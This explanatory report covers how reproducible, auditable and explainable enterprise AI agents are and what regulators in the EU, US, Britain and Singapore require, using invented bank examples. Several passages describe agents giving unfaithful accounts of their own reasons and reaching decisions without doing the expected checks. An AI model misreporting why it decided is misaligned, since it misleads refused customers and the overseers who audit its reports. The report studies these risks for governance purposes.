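# Determinism, audit trails and human approval in enterprise AI agents: what can be reproduced and explained to regulators

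## How an enterprise agent works and what it means to reproduce, audit and explain it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and carrying out steps towards a goal. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, adopted nearly the same definition after a couple of years of avoiding the word, which everyone seemed to understand differently. An enterprise agent is one that a company uses in its own business and gives access to its records and systems.

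Financial firms are among those trying out AI agents. Staff of FINRA, the body that oversees brokers in the United States, have asked member firms what they are doing with agents. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a FINRA executive, lists agents that detect fraud, monitor money-laundering alerts and execute trades among the types the industry is beginning to explore. Ruppert also warns that an agent's many steps can make an outcome hard to trace or explain. A conventional program with fixed rules gives the same answer whenever it gets the same data, and an auditor can read the rules to find out why. An agent may give different answers to the same data, and an auditor may not be able to find out why it gave a particular one.

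### How a language model produces text

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide, an English token averages about four characters, and "ChatGPT is great!" is six tokens.

Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software then picks one token, usually by sampling, which means picking at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds the token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the model produces a token that marks the end.

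Temperature controls how much the less likely tokens get a chance. The software divides every score by the temperature τ before it applies softmax, so that a token with score u has the probability exp(u/τ) divided by the sum of exp(u/τ) over all tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the words "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary cut down to four possible next words:

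| Next word | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token instead of sampling at random, so in theory the same input always gives the same text. In practice, the text can still vary slightly, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that this happens mainly because rounding in the arithmetic changes with the number of requests a server processes together. Temperature 0 therefore does not guarantee bitwise determinism, which means that the same input always gives output identical to the last bit.

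A seed instead controls the random draws. Computers generate "random" numbers with a formula that needs a starting value, called the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. Suppose each draw is a number between 0 and 1, and at temperature 1 a draw below 0.44 gives "all" and one between 0.44 and 0.77 gives "the". A draw of 0.20 gives "all" every time, but a draw very close to 0.44 may give either word, because a rounding difference can move the boundary past it. Once one token differs, the model computes every later token from a different text.

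Providers try to return the same output when a request is repeated with the same seed, but they don't guarantee it. OpenAI also supplies a fingerprint of the system that served the request. The fingerprint changes when OpenAI alters its infrastructure, perhaps a few times a year. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint both match, and that longer outputs generally vary more.

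A company may not have these controls on the newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the temperature setting from requests to GPT-6 when its reasoning is on, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* requires them to omit it for Claude Fable 5.2. In its advice on moving to Claude Opus 5, Anthropic adds that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. A user who posted *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* on OpenAI's forum found no seed setting in the Responses API, the interface that GPT-6 Astra requires for work with tools. Both companies' models also generate working text, which the companies call reasoning or thinking, before they answer. The answer depends on all of this text, and its length can differ from one request to the next.

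### From model to agent

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers write instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools with the inputs each one takes, and send both to the model along with the case. The model may respond with a tool call, which is a request for software to do something, such as query a database or send a payment. The company's or the provider's code carries out the request, since the model "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). The code then sends the model the whole conversation so far, which OpenAI describes as the tool definitions, the original prompt, the tool call and its output. The model responds with another tool call or a final answer, and the process repeats until the task is complete.

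A run is an agent's complete execution on one case, from input to final result. A trace is the ordered record of a run's model inputs and outputs, tool calls, results and errors.

Each tool result is added to the text from which the model computes its next step, so a small difference early on can change the rest of the run. Suppose a run has ten independent decision points, and at each one the model takes its usual option 95% of the time. It will then take the usual option at all ten points in only about 60% of runs (0.95 to the tenth power).

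The code around the model affects the result too. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on synthetic financial tasks at IBM. The code gave each agent at most five turns and then looked for an allowed decision in the model's text. If it found none, it filled in a default, which for payment alerts was "investigate". The logs do not show which decisions were defaults and which were written by a model.

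### An invented payment alert

In this invented case, a bank uses an agent to triage alerts from its payment monitoring. One alert concerns a £48,000 payment to a beneficiary the customer has never paid before. The agent calls three tools: a sanctions check on the beneficiary, a customer profile and a risk score. It then recommends one of three actions. "Escalate" passes the alert to the bank's financial crime team, "dismiss" closes it, and "investigate" asks an analyst to gather more facts. Khatchadourian used the same tools and labels in a test with 50 made-up alerts.

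In one run the sanctions check returns no match, the profile contains nothing unusual and the risk score is medium. The agent recommends "investigate".

Suppose the model gave "investigate" a probability of 0.6 and "escalate" 0.4 when it wrote the recommendation's label. If the bank repeats that last step at temperature 1, it gets "escalate" about 40% of the time. At temperature 0.1 it gets "escalate" less than 2% of the time, and at temperature 0 practically never. Lowering the temperature makes the label more consistent, but it doesn't make the evidence about the payment any clearer, and the bank loses the variation in outputs that showed the decision was close.

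### Where variation enters

If the bank runs the agent on the same alert a month later, the recommendation may differ for any of these reasons:

- Sampling: a different draw can change the label directly, or lead the agent to call other tools first.
- Arithmetic: rounding can tip a choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores.
- Model updates: a provider can replace a model and keep its name. OpenAI's *Changelog* has an example from 24 June 2026, when the company updated the model behind the name "chat-latest".
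- Changed prompts: someone at the bank may have reworded the system prompt or a tool's description. Other files count as well. OpenAI strongly recommends that developers audit every file GPT-6 Astra can read for instructions that could influence it.
- Changed data behind the tools: the sanctions list has grown, or the customer's profile has changed. If the bank released the payment, the beneficiary is no longer new.
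- Timing: GPT-6 can carry on working while a slow tool runs, so the order in which results reach the model may depend on which system answers first. OpenAI also has an experimental setting that feeds an agent periodic reminders of the current time.
- Human replies: an agent may ask an analyst a question, and two analysts may answer it differently. Users can also send GPT-6 new instructions in the middle of a task.

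The bank controls some of these, such as its prompts, but others are up to the provider, and the bank may learn of changes to them late or not at all. Several can also change at once, and the bank then cannot tell from a different recommendation which change caused it.

It therefore matters whether the bank reruns or replays the case. In a rerun, the bank runs the agent afresh on an old case, and the result may differ for any reason on the list. In a replay, the bank runs the agent again under stated conditions, and someone compares the new run with the retained record of the original. The bank can feed the agent the tool results it saved the first time, which rules out changed data as the cause of any difference. Khatchadourian points out that saved results are not enough if the agent makes a call it did not make originally, so the bank needs a rule for those calls.

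### Four different aims

People who want an agent to be "auditable" may want to reproduce its output, reconstruct what happened, explain why it happened, or show that the result was right. Each aim requires different evidence, and an agent can meet one but not another. The law that applies to a company determines which of them it owes to a regulator.

Getting the same output again is the easiest to test, because it takes only repeated runs and a comparison. It is also easy to overrate because, as Khatchadourian writes, "a constant wrong answer has perfect agreement." If the bank's sanctions tool searches for the beneficiary's trading name but the sanctions list contains only the legal name, the agent might wrongly dismiss the £48,000 alert in all of a hundred runs.

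A repeated answer also doesn't mean that the agent repeated the work. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, a data record with a negative trade price, Claude Sonnet 4 chose "quarantine" in all three runs but called the tool that escalates a problem to a human in only one. A text-only configuration of another model, Granite 3.3, returned the same decision in all eight runs of each of the 50 payment alerts without looking anything up.

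Reconstruction means establishing from records what happened in a run, without executing the model again. It can succeed even when the run cannot be repeated. Suppose the bank had used "gpt-5.2-chat-latest", for which OpenAI announced a shutdown date of 10 August 2026. After the shutdown, nobody can rerun the alert on that model. If the bank kept the trace, an auditor can still establish that the agent ran the sanctions check, got no match and recommended "investigate". To find out who then acted on the recommendation, the auditor needs an audit trail. An audit trail consists of traces kept with approvals, versions and identities, so that an outsider can check who or what took each action, and when.

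Auditors can't reconstruct what an agent did from incomplete logs, even when the agent behaves identically each time. Khatchadourian's logs reliably contain the names of the tools but not always their inputs and results. From a log with only tool names, an auditor at the bank could tell that the agent had looked up a customer profile, but not which customer's.

Explaining a decision goes further, because it requires a faithful explanation, meaning a stated reason that reflects what actually produced the decision. Even a good trace may not contain one. In the negative price case, the records show the order of the tool calls in all three runs, but Khatchadourian could not establish from them why the runs diverged. The model's working text might help, but according to Anthropic, Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards return it empty unless the developer asks for a summary.

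The agent's explanation of its own decisions also needs checking. For example, the agent may write that it recommended "investigate" because £48,000 is a large sum for this customer, and the customer's profile may support that. But if the agent makes the same recommendation for a payment of £480, with everything else unchanged, the size of the payment probably didn't determine the recommendation. In another case, the agent dismisses the alert because, it says, the profile lists the beneficiary as the customer's own savings account. If the bank deletes that entry and repeats the run several times, and the agent stops dismissing the alert, that is fair evidence that the explanation was faithful, although the decision was still wrong if the entry was false.

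To show that a result was right, the bank needs a standard from outside the agent, such as its written policy, an experienced analyst's judgement or what the payment later turned out to be. A run doesn't have to be repeatable to be right, since two runs may call the tools in a different order and both correctly escalate a fraudulent payment. One correct result is also weak evidence that the agent is reliable. In the close call described earlier, the probabilities were 0.6 for "investigate" and 0.4 for "escalate". If the payment was in fact fraudulent and "escalate" was the right answer, the agent would get this case wrong more often than not, but an auditor who happened to pull a run that ended in "escalate" would find a complete trace and a correct recommendation.

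## Establishing what regulators ask for

The major rules on enterprise agents in the EU, the United States, Britain and Singapore contain four kinds of duties: to keep records, to give reasons, to have people oversee the system, and to validate it (check that it works as intended). None of them requires a company to get identical output when it reruns an old case. A company's duties depend mostly on what the agent does and whom it affects.

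Two invented agents show the difference. One is the bank's payment-alert agent from the earlier example. The other, used by the same bank's lending department, reads consumer loan applications, looks up each applicant's income and debts, and recommends approval or refusal. Suppose the bank has customers in both the EU and the United States.

### Which rules apply, and when

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, law enforcement and assessing a person's creditworthiness. The lending agent is therefore high-risk. The payment-alert agent probably isn't, because Annex III doesn't list payment monitoring and its entry on credit excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

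The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A bank that buys a finished lending agent is a deployer, while a bank that builds one for itself on a rented language model is normally both provider and deployer.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems in products, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, and the duties were delayed mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. Cooley's overview lists no change to the content of the duties on logs, human oversight or explanations.

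A system lawfully on the market before the new date can stay outside these duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly. To rely on this, a bank would have to show what it changed and when. That may be difficult if the supplier updates the agent's underlying model.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines of 2026, a high-risk AI system stays high-risk even if a bank employee approves each recommendation, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. Splitting the work among agents doesn't change the classification either. If one agent gathers an applicant's data, another scores it and a third drafts the decision, the draft guidelines treat all three as a single system. The guidelines were still open to revision in June 2026, so a company should check for a final version before relying on their wording.

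The standards most relevant to agents are also late. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. ISO/IEC 24970, an international project, covers only logging. Once the Commission lists a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers, but following a draft does not create that presumption.

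In the US, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The three regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

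A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and says a bank's own risk management should determine suitable governance and controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical or economic theory behind it. The payment-alert agent would therefore not be a "model" under SR 26-2, and nor would a simple rule that blocks its output. The risk score the agent looks up probably would be, if a statistical model produces it.

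In *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice published the same day, the OCC promised that a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, would come "in the near future". The agencies had apparently not published the request by early December 2026.

On 4 November, the OCC announced a framework for examiners who assess how banks use AI (*Super Intelligence*, 2026). The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean what earlier laws call artificial intelligence, so the term covers ordinary agents as well as more advanced systems. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems (OCC, 2026), which makes it the closest thing US national banks have to official guidance on agents.

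The framework bases controls on the consequences of a system's use. By the OCC's reasoning, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The payment-alert agent needs tighter controls if it can release a payment than if it only writes a recommendation, even if the underlying model is the same.

None of this US guidance is binding. SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The law firm Morrison Foerster also regards the OCC framework as non-binding, but expects it to show what examiners may consider (*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

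By June 2026, examiners had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

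### Records

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it once it is in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where they include the times of each use and the identity of the people who verified a match.

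A bank therefore has to work out for itself what its lending agent must log. As with the payment alerts, recording the names of the tools the agent used would hardly be enough without their inputs and results.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26 requires deployers to do the same. Both must keep them for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records they already hold under financial services law. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

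The phrase "under their control" may leave a gap. A bank cannot log a hosted model's working text if the model's supplier keeps that text and returns only an answer, and the supplier may not be the provider of the lending system. The bank therefore has to settle by contract which records each party keeps.

US law sets longer retention periods for some records. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 covers the records of broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers lenders' records.

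| Rule | Who keeps the record | What | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Provider | Technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into use |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealer | Business communications, including internal ones | Three years |
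| FINRA Rule 4511 | Broker-dealer | Required records for which no other rule sets a period | Six years |
| Regulation B | Lender | Consumer's application, information used to judge it, notice of the decision | 25 months after the notice |

If the lending agent refuses a customer in the EU in January and the customer complains in September, a bank that kept its logs for only the AI Act's six-month minimum may no longer have the records to reconstruct the decision. The bank can't keep everything forever either, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. It needs a reason for the period it chooses, such as the time limit for legal claims.

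Rule 17a-4 also governs how broker-dealers store electronic records. A firm can use storage that nobody can overwrite. Since 2023 it can instead keep a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, from which it can re-create the original record. In this rule, re-creating means recovering a stored document. The firm must be able to retrieve a message that an agent sent to a customer, but it doesn't have to make the agent write it again.

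It is less clear how much of an agent's intermediate text counts as a business communication under the rule. In its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, and track which version of a model they used and when. For agents, it suggests monitoring which systems they can reach, tracking their actions and decisions, and limiting what they can do. The report creates no new duties, but a firm that follows this advice will have most of the records needed for a trace.

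### Reasons

Customers in the EU can already demand an explanation of some automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

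The EU's Court of Justice read "decision" broadly in its ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21, December 2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her, and SCHUFA argued that the decision was the bank's. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

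By the same reasoning, the lending agent's recommendation might count as the decision if bank staff nearly always follow it. The case concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't settle whether this applies to an agent and an employee in the same bank. But European data protection authorities had already taken a similar view, saying that a person must be able to change the decision and must really consider it, and that a token check does not count. Britain's version of the rule, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, likewise depends on whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

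In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), the court considered how much the company must then explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might help to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

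Under this ruling, giving a refused applicant the trace would not be enough. The bank would have to explain, for example, that the agent gave most weight to missed payments and would have recommended approval without them. That claim is hard to check if the agent's answer varies between runs. If the agent refuses the same application in six runs out of ten, a single approval with the missed payments removed proves little. The bank would need to run the application many times both with and without them.

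If the company invokes trade secrets, the ruling still requires it to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

Article 86 of the AI Act will give people affected by most stand-alone high-risk systems a further right to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of the system's output. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Article 86 isn't in the chapter whose duties the Omnibus postponed, but it depends on a system's high-risk status, so it will probably matter in practice only from December 2027.

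US lenders have a more specific duty under Regulation B. They must generally notify applicants of a decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If they refuse credit, they must give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or scored too low. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

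This is close to a legal duty to give a faithful explanation. If the lending agent refuses an applicant mainly because of a recent job change but writes that the income was too low, the letter breaks the rule, even though it is specific and easy to understand. A lender therefore has a legal as well as a technical reason to check whether a model's account of its own reasons can be trusted.

Regulation B distinguishes statistically sound credit scoring systems from "judgmental" systems, which cover everything else. An agent that weighs an application in text would probably count as judgmental. For these systems, the commentary says the reasons must relate to factors actually reviewed by "the person making the decision", a phrase that fits an agent poorly. The poor fit does not exempt the bank, because under the OCC framework, as Morrison Foerster notes, AI does not change a bank's legal obligations,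 even if its complexity makes an outcome harder to explain.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, is more flexible. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, set out 12 voluntary practices. One is to choose more explainable AI where appropriate and feasible, and otherwise to consider controls that make up for the lack of explanation. The FSB published its final report in October, according to a notice from the Bank of Japan (2026). A bank might use this approach for the payment-alert agent, where an analyst can check the facts independently. The bank would still have to give a refused loan applicant the reasons that the law requires.

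### Human oversight

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who has 20 seconds per loan application, or who needs a manager's permission to disagree with the agent, would be unlikely to meet this requirement.

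The Act requires a person to approve every output only in special cases, such as certain uses of biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For the lending agent, the provider and the bank can choose other measures, as long as the oversight is effective and fits the risk. The GDPR gives the bank a separate reason to involve people in individual decisions, since a decision with real human involvement isn't "solely" automated.

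The OCC framework distinguishes between two kinds of human oversight. Human-in-the-loop means that a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. Human-on-the-loop means that a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. According to Morrison Foerster, the choice may depend on the possible consequences, whether the action is reversible, how autonomous the agent is and how many cases it handles. For the payment-alert agent, a person could approve large payments before they are released and monitor routine requests for more information.

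Regulators have begun to doubt that reviewing individual outputs works as a general control. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important to retain overall accountability. Under that approach, someone at a bank using AI would answer for the whole process, including its design, testing and results, whether or not a person had looked at a given case.

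One reason is the volume of alerts. If the payment-alert agent handles 2,000 a day and a proper review takes five minutes, the bank needs about 21 analysts working eight-hour days to review them all. Regulated firms had made a similar argument at roundtables held by the Bank of England. According to the Bank's February summary, quoted in Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), agentic AI "challenged" the human-in-the-loop idea, and firms urged a shift towards testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. These firms would save money with fewer reviewers, so their view is weaker evidence than the officials'. Neither the officials' doubts nor the firms' arguments show how many errors a particular bank's reviewers miss.

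One alternative is to have AI oversee other AI. Shaping Tomorrow reports that members of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, are experimenting with this, while IOSCO notes rising concern about control and accountability. The FSB also accepted in its June report that human review has limits at scale, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

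In a response to the FSB's consultation, Shankar approves of the report's controls for agents, which include individual identifiers, limits on their actions and monitoring of intermediate steps. Shankar objects that the FSB's categories of oversight include no test of whether the oversight is independent of the system it oversees. In one of the FSB's examples, a person intervenes when the AI's output has low confidence. If an agent searches the sanctions list under the wrong name, its output may have high confidence each time, in which case no one would intervene.

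Despite these doubts, Article 14 still requires human oversight, and the FSB's June report recommends oversight that fits an agent's risk, autonomy and complexity. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a workshop that presented human-in-the-loop, adversarial testing and auditable documentation as ways to help explain generative AI. The consortium is a group of outside experts hosted by the Bank. A bank can therefore cite the officials' doubts as a reason not to rely on human approval alone, but not as a reason to remove human oversight.

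### Validation

SR 26-2 describes how a bank should validate a conventional model. Validators assess the model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it in use. They need enough expertise, independence and influence to get problems fixed. Validation usually comes before first use. If the bank needs the model sooner, it should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

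These principles don't formally cover agents, but they are a natural starting point. For the payment-alert agent, a validator could compare the agent's past recommendations with what the bank later learned about the payments, and check whether performance drops when customers start using a new type of payment. The guidance also expects banks to validate products they buy, even when the vendor doesn't disclose its code or data. A bank could do this by running its own cases through the vendor's agent.

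The OCC's November framework adapts this approach to agents. According to Morrison Foerster, some of the older principles "may be instructive", but the bank may adapt the scope and frequency of the work to an agent's non-determinism, its rate of change and its reliance on models that others continuously update. Monitoring thresholds may allow for expected variability. So the OCC assumes that an agent's output will vary, and lets the bank decide how much variation to accept for a given use. The bank should also monitor rare events that could cause serious harm, because good average results can hide them.

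The AI Act takes a similar view of high-risk systems. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider sets in advance. Article 15 requires systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Performance can be consistent even when the output varies. A lending agent, for example, could word its recommendation differently each time and still be right in 97% of test cases every month.

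In Britain, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has had principles for model risk in force since May 2024. They include independent validation and apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. In October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's other main financial regulator, published examples of what firms do well and badly with AI (FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026)).

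In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover agents. They would apply to all financial institutions in the country and call for controls such as testing, human oversight and monitoring, in proportion to the risk.

### Whether any rule requires exact repetition

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) comes closest to explicitly asking for reproducibility. Its December 2024 paper on how banks manage AI models discusses it together with auditability. The aim is to document data, code and settings well enough for another person to repeat and check the development work. The paper describes good practice rather than binding rules, and it doesn't require a hosted language model to return the same text every time.

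A bank could still become obliged to repeat decisions exactly. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, so if those instructions specify a model version and settings, the bank must use them. A bank might also promise in its own policy that every decision can be repeated exactly. An examiner could then find that it had broken that policy, even though no law required the promise. A safer policy would be to keep the original trace and test how much the agent varies.

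Variation can also cause legal trouble where no rule requires repeatable outputs. If two applicants with the same finances get different answers, the refused one may suspect discrimination. A bank that doesn't know how often its agent changes its answer will find it harder to show that the difference came from chance rather than a protected characteristic such as sex or race. Identical outputs would not prove that the bank was fair, since an agent can discriminate consistently.

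| Duty | Evidence that would help meet it | Exact repetition needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs of a high-risk system (AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Traces with times, inputs and results, kept for at least six months | No |
| Preserve broker-dealer records (SEC Rule 17a-4) | Original records in storage nobody can overwrite, or with a full audit trail of changes | No, but the firm must be able to recover the original record |
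| Explain an automated decision (GDPR, Articles 15 and 22) | Plain account of how the agent used the person's data, supported by tests with changed data | No, but the tests may need many runs |
| Explain a high-risk system's role (AI Act, Article 86) | Account of what the agent contributed and of the decision's main elements | No |
| Give reasons for refusing credit (Regulation B) | Notice with specific reasons, and evidence that they actually produced the refusal | No |
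| Oversee a high-risk system (AI Act, Articles 14 and 26) | Trained staff with authority to intervene, and records of when they did | No |
| Test a high-risk system (AI Act, Articles 9 and 15) | Results against thresholds set in advance, and monitoring over time | No, but performance must be consistent |
| Govern agents at a US bank (SR 26-2 and OCC framework, both non-binding) | Named owner, list of permitted actions, validation and monitoring suited to the risk | No |

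## Making the model return the same output for the same input

No rule requires exact repetition, but it would make some of a bank's duties easier. For example, to test whether missed payments led the lending agent to refuse an applicant, the bank would need to run the agent only twice, once with the missed payments and once without, provided that the agent's tools also returned the same data.

Even at temperature 0, the text can change on an ordinary server because of the way computers add numbers.

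### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. If a computer kept only three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 would come to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. How much gets lost depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines gives an extreme example with 0.1 and 10²⁰ (a 1 followed by 20 zeros):

- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰
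- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1, because the two large numbers cancel out first.

Thinking Machines also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. It got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the correct answer of zero.

Language models commonly calculate in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders gives different totals in BF16 but the same total in FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven digits.

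A model computes its token scores from sums of thousands of numbers. It usually runs on GPUs, processors with many cores that work in parallel, and several cores may share one long sum. The operations a model needs to produce text normally combine the cores' results in a fixed order. In a test by Thinking Machines, a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and returned exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines disagrees with Yuan and colleagues, who describe the order of addition roughly as depending on which core finishes first.

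That order can change with the number of requests on the server. Servers process requests from different users together in batches. In a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for one request. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and add up the partial sums. This groups the numbers differently, which changes the rounding.

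Suppose the bank sends the same payment alert to a hosted model at 3 a.m. and at 11 a.m. The server might process it alongside three other requests the first time and sixty the second, and the scores would differ slightly. No information leaks from the other users' requests into the bank's, but the bank can't control or find out how busy the server is.

These differences usually don't change the output, because the most likely token stays the most likely, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the top candidates for a model's next token at temperature 0 were "know" and "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model picked "have" instead, and each run then continued from a different text.

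In the earlier £48,000 payment example, the gap between "investigate" and "escalate" was too wide for rounding to reverse. But a model may write thousands of tokens of working text before the label. A near tie between tokens anywhere in that text can change the reasoning that follows, and possibly the label.

Thinking Machines tested this by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After Thinking Machines changed the software so that the batch no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

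### How much the results change

A model can change its wording and still reach the same decision. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 1,319 school maths problems through SGLang, an open-source program for running models on one's own servers, with its standard settings and temperature 0. They sent the problems eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. With Qwen3-30B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the counts were 484 and 16.

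Qwen3-30B's overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, even though its answer to about one problem in 40 depended on how busy the server was. A bank that monitored only accuracy would have missed these changes. The share of answers that change could be higher for borderline loan applications.

The effect is larger in reasoning models, which write long working text before they answer. In the NeurIPS paper *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 setups on AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems, at temperature 0. FP16 is a 16-bit format that keeps slightly more digits than BF16.

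| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Length of output, BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the accuracy by 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set, the first model's accuracy varied by only about one point in BF16, but over 90% of its outputs differed between setups at some point in the text. All four models are also small, and much larger ones might behave differently.

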